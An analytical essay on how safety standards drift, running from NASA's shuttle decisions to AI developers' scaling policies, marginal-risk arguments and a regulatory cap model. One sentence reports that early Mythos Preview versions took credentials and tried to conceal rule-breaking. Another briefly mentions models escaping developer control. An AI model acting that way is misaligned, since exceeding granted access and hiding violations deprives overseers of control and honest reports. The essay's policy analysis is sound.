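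The successful flights were only weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss. If the engineers were right, there was still a 79% chance of that happening. Someone who thought the two figures equally likely beforehand should have been only 56% confident in the managers' figure after those flights. The erosion supported the engineers' figure. If such damage was ten times as likely at a risk of 1 in 100 as at 1 in 100,000, the flights and the damage together favoured the engineers' figure by about eight to one.

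The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that NASA's staff had mostly followed the rules. At each review they judged a little more damage to be an acceptable risk, and that level became the standard for the next review. If Vaughan is right, stricter enforcement would not have saved the crew, because the standard had moved. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after insulating foam hit its wing. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

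Feynman found the same drift in the shuttle's main engines. The original rule allowed an engine to run for only half as long as two sample engines had run without failure. Turbine blades then began to crack, in one case after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. Halving that time would have given a limit of about 690 seconds. NASA instead set the limit at 1,375, even though some experiments showed cracks after as little as 1,150. It also stopped treating cracks as failures and counted only blades that broke completely, so by its definition no engine had ever failed.

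But an organisation cannot ground its fleet for every surprise, and some anomalies turn out to be harmless. Feynman accepted that the cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them. The engines had also improved with experience. Of 16 serious failures in about 250,000 seconds of running, 13 came in the first half of that time. A good record is sound evidence when engineers understand and fix each fault, but not when they only know that the fault has not killed anyone yet.

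The shuttle's flight software shows that drift is avoidable. A separate group tested each release as a hostile customer would, and treated any error as very serious even though no flight had been at risk. The group found only about six errors at this late stage of testing in the programme's whole history. The testers judged the software by its test results and gave it no credit for earlier safe flights.

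AI developers have reasoned in both ways. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic uses its experience with earlier models as one of four arguments that its new ones have no severe hidden misalignment. Those earlier models include early versions of Mythos Preview that took credentials and tried to conceal rule-breaking, so, like NASA's record, Anthropic's contains warnings. The other three arguments, which concern how Anthropic trained and tested the new models, deserve more weight.

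The same report contains a better example. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's bioweapon classifiers had been off for 11 months in exchanges with contractors. Anthropic lowered its February verdict in response. A company that reasoned as NASA did could instead have taken 11 uneventful months as a sign that contractors did not need the classifiers.

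### The moving baseline

It is natural for a developer to consider marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what other systems already pose. But if every developer compares itself only with the others, none of them is measuring against a fixed level of risk, and the total can rise indefinitely.

Suppose several developers all follow the rule that a new model may be at most 10% riskier than the riskiest model already available. The riskiest model at the start has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a specified catastrophe, and each release is as risky as the rule allows.

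| Release | Riskiest model already available | New model | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.10% a year | 0.11% a year | 0.01 |
| 10th | 0.24% a year | 0.26% a year | 0.02 |
| 25th | 0.98% a year | 1.08% a year | 0.10 |
| 50th | 10.7% a year | 11.7% a year | 1.1 |

If five developers each release five models a year, they reach the 50th release in two years. By then, the risk has risen more than a hundredfold, even though every developer can truthfully say that its model was only slightly riskier than one already in use.

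Marginal risk can mislead even when total risk stays the same. Suppose five companies offer models that are equally useful for planning an attack, and there is a 2% chance per year that somebody uses one of them to cause a disaster. If one company withdrew its model, attackers would switch to the other four, and the risk would stay at about 2%. Each company's marginal risk is therefore close to zero, even though the risk would disappear if all five withdrew. The five marginal risks add up to almost nothing because each company assumes the other four will keep offering their models.

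The argument that other models already pose the same risk is strong when one model can substitute for another, as when Anthropic found that weaker models could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. Withholding a model then deprives users of its benefits and protects hardly anyone. But the argument does not work for a model that might escape its developer's control. A rival's dangerous model doesn't make the developer's own model any less likely to escape, so each model adds to the total risk.

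The three largest developers all leave some room for this reasoning. OpenAI and Google may both settle for weaker safeguards if their rivals do not adopt comparably strong ones.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out the most detailed procedure. If Anthropic finds that the absolute risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by its small marginal contribution, it must publish extra analysis. This covers how its safeguards compare with its rivals', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, in addition to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

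These are useful safeguards, especially the duty to state the absolute risk as well as the marginal one. But the procedure starts only once Anthropic has judged the industry's risk to be high, so repeated "low" verdicts would never trigger it. The policy also defines a marginal analysis as one that considers risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Those risks are avoidable if the systems' developers justify their own releases by pointing to Anthropic.

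Comparison with rivals can also raise standards. Anthropic promises a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that would greatly reduce its own main risks and cost it no more than it cost the rival. It will not necessarily delay a model to do so. It also promises to delay development if necessary to match its rivals' overall safety. This second promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every developer of comparable models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, so one rival that cannot make that case is enough to suspend it.

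### Rules that change when they bind

A developer can also make the comparison honestly but change the rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks acceptable. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced that general promise with public goals, regular risk reports and a much narrower promise to delay.

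Anthropic's main reason was that the total risk depends on what every developer does. If it paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advanced, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Whether one developer's pause makes the world safer depends on how others respond. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 4% if everyone continues. If Anthropic pauses and its rivals ignore it, a less careful company takes the lead and the risk rises to 5%. If the pause persuades governments or rivals to slow down as well, the risk falls to 1%. The pause lowers the expected risk only if it has more than a 25% chance of persuading them. People who disagree about pausing mostly disagree about numbers like these.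 Any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument for continuing, but such developers cannot all be right about being the more careful one.

#### The case for the change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, had pushed for it for about a year and considers it an improvement rather than a sad necessity. He thinks the old policy worked when it set ambitious but achievable goals, such as making models harder to jailbreak for weapons work. Later goals, such as protecting model weights from the strongest states, were so far out of reach that they barely guided anyone's work. They also pressured the staff who assessed risk, because finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced the company to stop.

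Karnofsky also expects a long period in which a developer can no longer show that its models are safe but cannot show that they are dangerous either. A company that paused during that period might look alarmist and encourage its competitors. He does not rule out a unilateral pause but thinks nobody can yet specify in advance when one would help.

Williams and Freund, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, reacted badly to the change at first and then became more positive. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* compares three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused when necessary, which they thought it was unlikely to do. It could have kept the promise but used the exception for careless rivals, which would have encouraged it to understate its marginal risk. The third option, which they prefer, was to drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They argue that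 honest limits are better than commitments a company will not keep.

Williams and Freund still have serious concerns. A pause would have been a credible warning that could have moved governments to act, whereas admitting high risk in a report that defends a release would not. Eleven other companies have adopted similar policies since 2023, and some may copy the weaker promise without the added openness. Williams and Freund also argue that if regulation is the only solution to the problem Anthropic describes, the company should campaign harder for it. Amodei's November proposal for binding rules on all frontier developers partly answers that criticism.

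#### The charge of broken promises

Zvi Mowshowitz is much harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. For outsiders, the point of the old safety levels was to make the company act as agreed even when that became expensive, or admit that it had not. Anthropic now asks for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, and it judges the argument's strength itself. Mowshowitz thinks a company can always convince itself if the release matters enough, so outsiders can only trust it.

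Mowshowitz also notices a gap in Anthropic's promises about competitors. The promises cover cases where Anthropic has a clear lead or all serious rivals have strong safeguards, but not the case where a close rival has weak ones, which Mowshowitz considers the most likely.

The change matters most when Anthropic does not know what its rivals are doing. As Williams and Freund explain, the old policy began with strong safeguards and let Anthropic lower them if others did not have them. The new policy begins with weaker requirements and raises them if others do more or if Anthropic is clearly ahead. A company often cannot see its rivals' safeguards, and in that case Anthropic's default has shifted from caution towards continuing.

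Karnofsky makes a good point about distorted assessments, but it does not show that the consequence had to be removed. The pressure arose because finding a dangerous capability would be very damaging to the company, and the company itself decided whether it had found one. Anthropic made such a finding much less damaging to itself. It could instead have let someone outside the company decide, though Karnofsky considers outside review too new to depend on yet.

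The record since February supports both sides. Anthropic met its goal for testing classifiers almost three months early, despite having expressed only "moderate confidence" in its roadmap. This supports the claim that achievable goals drive work. In November it announced that it had activated part of its policy shortly before its shares went on public sale, according to a Financial Times report cited in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). It also postponed its next training run and paused the general release of new advanced models. Mowshowitz had feared that the company would lose the ability to pause, and these decisions suggest it has not. But they were largely voluntary, so Anthropic can also choose to reverse them.

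#### Costs already paid

Money already spent adds to the pressure to relax a rule. Suppose a model will cost $5 billion to train, earn $6 billion and cause $3 billion of expected harm, which the developer fully takes into account. Before training, the project has an expected net loss of $2 billion, so the developer should not begin. If it trains the model anyway, perhaps because it underestimated the harm, it cannot recover the $5 billion, and releasing the model now brings an expected net gain of $3 billion. The developer can therefore reason correctly at the second gate and still proceed with a project it should have rejected at the first. The *sunk-cost fallacy*, a reluctance to waste past spending, would make the developer even more likely to proceed.

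A gate therefore has more influence if it comes before the largest expense, because afterwards people have the most to lose by following its rule. Feynman describes how, when NASA engineers could not meet strict criteria in time for the launch schedule, officials changed the criteria, "often with apparently logical arguments", so that the shuttles could still fly.

### Safety gains spent on speed

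Even a developer that keeps its rules and improves its safeguards may not reduce its risk, because better protection makes a larger stage look acceptable. Economists call this *risk compensation*. In an experiment in Munich, taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, apparently because the drivers with anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively.

Let s be the factor by which better safeguards reduce the risk of each use, and suppose that the developer responds by multiplying exposure by s^β, where β (beta) measures how much of the gain it spends. Then

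new total risk = old total risk × s^(β − 1)

If better safeguards make each use ten times safer and β is 0.5, use grows about threefold and total risk falls by about two thirds. If β is 1, use grows tenfold and total risk doesn't change. If β is 1.2, use grows about sixteenfold and total risk rises by 58%.

A rule that allows the next stage whenever risk is below a fixed limit tends to push β towards 1. Each improvement in safety lets the developer move on sooner, until the risk is back at the limit. Repeating this over many stages produces the constant schedule, under which the harm eventually becomes certain.

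NASA planned to use up its margin in a similar way. It had been running the shuttle's engines at 104% of their rated power and intended to run them at 109% to carry heavier payloads. Engineers estimated that turbine blades would crack in about half the time at 109%. They had also reshaped and insulated the blades, which had not cracked since. If that fix doubled the blades' life, the extra power would have cancelled the gain. Managers had suggested cutting back the expensive software tests because they thought the tests were unnecessary so late in the shuttle programme. Feynman opposed this because even a small change to one part of the software could cause errors elsewhere.

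Anthropic's staff did something similar when they gave Mythos Preview wider permissions because it was so reliable. Safeguards can also make a new stage possible. The classifiers around Fable 5 made each request safer, but they were also the reason Anthropic could offer a model of that class to the general public. Determining whether they lowered total risk would require comparing public access with classifiers to restricted access without them.

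It is often right to let greater use offset some of a safety improvement, because a technology's value comes from its use. Airlines carry about ten times as many passengers as in the early 1970s, yet far fewer people die in airliner crashes each year, because safety improved faster than air travel grew. Companies would also invest less in safety if it never allowed them to do more. The problem arises when nobody decides in advance how much of an improvement should go towards reducing total risk. A developer could, for example, commit to letting exposure grow only threefold when its safeguards become ten times as good.

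### Why a hard cap can beat good incentives

Some of this drift comes from poor reasoning, which better analysts might correct. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) shows that risk can also climb when a developer learns honestly and reasons perfectly.

In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and at first a developer and a regulator agree on the probability of each. The developer then chooses the technology's level, l, which could stand for the size of a model or the number of its users and can never fall. As l rises, the developer privately learns about whether the technology is harmful. The regulator sees l but does not know what the developer will learn, how fast, or whether it can learn anything. For any given belief, the developer wants a level at least as high as the regulator does, for example because other people would bear part of the harm.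 The regulator can tax or subsidise each level, but it cannot make the payment depend on whether the technology proves harmful.

#### Growing but weak optimism

Koh and Sanguanmoo call the dangerous situation "growing but weak optimism". As development continues without bad news, the developer correctly becomes more confident. At every point it is just confident enough to continue, but the regulator would need more confidence to agree.

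In one example, taking a harmful technology to level l costs the developer e^(al) and the regulator e^(bl), where a and b measure how strongly each dislikes risk. Taking a beneficial technology further brings smaller and smaller gains. Without further information, the developer is willing to go as far as level l if its doubt, the probability that the technology is harmful, is no more than

1 / (1 + e^(2al))

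Suppose a harmful technology would produce bad news just often enough that the absence of bad news keeps the developer's doubt exactly at this level. As l rises, the doubt shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−2al), while the regulator's loss grows in proportion to e^(bl). If b is greater than 2a, the loss grows faster than the doubt shrinks. The table uses a = 1 and b = 3, and multiplies the doubt by the loss at each level l.

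| Level reached | Developer's doubt | Developer's expected loss from harm | Regulator's expected loss from harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.32 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.13 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 0.25% | 0.05 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.005% | 0.007 | 148 |

Each step looks safer to the developer than the last because the developer's expected loss keeps falling. The regulator's expected loss keeps rising, and it has no upper limit if development can continue without limit. With a doubt of 1.8%, the regulator would have wanted to stop at level 0.67, a third of the developer's level. Real losses cannot be infinite, but the largest possible loss from AI may be human extinction.

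This pattern is plausible for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, because a long period without a disaster gives good reason for more confidence. A steady tax on development does not solve the problem. The developer needs more confidence before it will pay, but in the worst case it still proceeds in the same way. A tax that rises steeply enough can work, because it eventually makes further development unattractive whatever the developer believes.

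#### Why the cap works

Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that gives the regulator the best result under the worst possible learning process. Their answer is a fixed fee for starting, no further charge up to a level L, and a prohibition beyond it. Let U(l) and V(l) be the developer's and the regulator's expected benefits from level l under their initial beliefs. The cap L is the level that maximises

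[U(l) − U(0)] + V(l)

and the fee equals U(L) − U(0), which is all the developer expects to gain by reaching the cap.

Below the cap, the developer can still respond to bad news. If it wants to stop, the regulator would want to stop too, because the regulator is always at least as cautious. A tax on each further step could instead make the developer stop when both sides would gain from continuing. At the cap, the developer has to stop whether or not its optimism is justified.

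If the developer learns nothing, it goes straight to the cap. If it learns something, it either still goes to the cap or stops early, which is no worse for the regulator. So private learning cannot make the regulator worse off on average than no learning. No other rule can guarantee more, because the developer might learn nothing, and this rule already gives the best result in that case.

The developer's benefit appears in the formula for L because the regulator collects it through the fee. A regulator that cares little about revenue should set the cap close to the level that maximises V alone. That cap seems more suitable for catastrophic risks, where a larger fee would be a poor reason to allow more danger.

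The model has only one developer, so it leaves out competition between companies. A cap that bound one company but not its rivals would bring back the argument that stopping leaves the world less safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that making the developer pay for harm afterwards narrows the gap between the two sides, but does not close it if the developer can pay only a limited amount.

#### A regulator that learns

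If the regulator also learns, the best rule is an *adaptive* cap, which rises or falls with the regulator's beliefs. The regulator may allow a little more development if what it expects to learn is worth the risk.

A simple case shows how much its beliefs matter. Suppose a beneficial technology is worth l to society at level l, and a harmful one costs l + l²/2. The developer gains or loses only l and ignores the rest of the harm. It will then continue without limit whenever it thinks the technology is more likely than not to be beneficial. If μ is the probability that the technology is beneficial, a regulator that cares little about revenue and expects to learn nothing more should set the cap at

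L = μ/(1 − μ) − 1

The cap is 3 at 80% confidence and 8 at 90%. If new evidence lowers confidence to 70%, the cap falls to 1.3, and a developer already at level 2 must stop at once but cannot undo what it has done.

The regulator should move the cap only on its own evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that asking the developer for reports does not improve the guarantee. A developer with weak grounds for optimism wants to continue just as much as one with strong grounds, so both would send whatever report raised the cap. So a company's statement that its model is safe should not raise the cap by itself, but a test that the regulator can check might. The regulator's standards can also slip, as NASA's did, if it treats every year without an incident as proof of safety and raises the cap as a result.

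#### The cost of a low cap

A cap that stops developers whose optimism rests on weak evidence also stops those with strong evidence. Sometimes the developer will have learned that the technology really is safe, and the regulator would let the developer continue if it had the same information. But no rule that holds up under every learning process can distinguish the two cases.

In the example, a regulator with 80% confidence stops development at 3. If the technology is beneficial, society gains 3 instead of the 8 it would gain under a cap based on 90% confidence. If the technology is harmful, the lower cap limits the loss to 7.5 instead of 40. A cap of 3 is the better choice at 80% confidence, but there is still a four in five chance that it limits a beneficial technology. For AI, that could mean slower progress on new medicines or on defences against cyberattacks. The regulator can reduce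 this downside by paying for its own tests, since firm evidence of safety would let it raise the cap without relying on the developer's claims.
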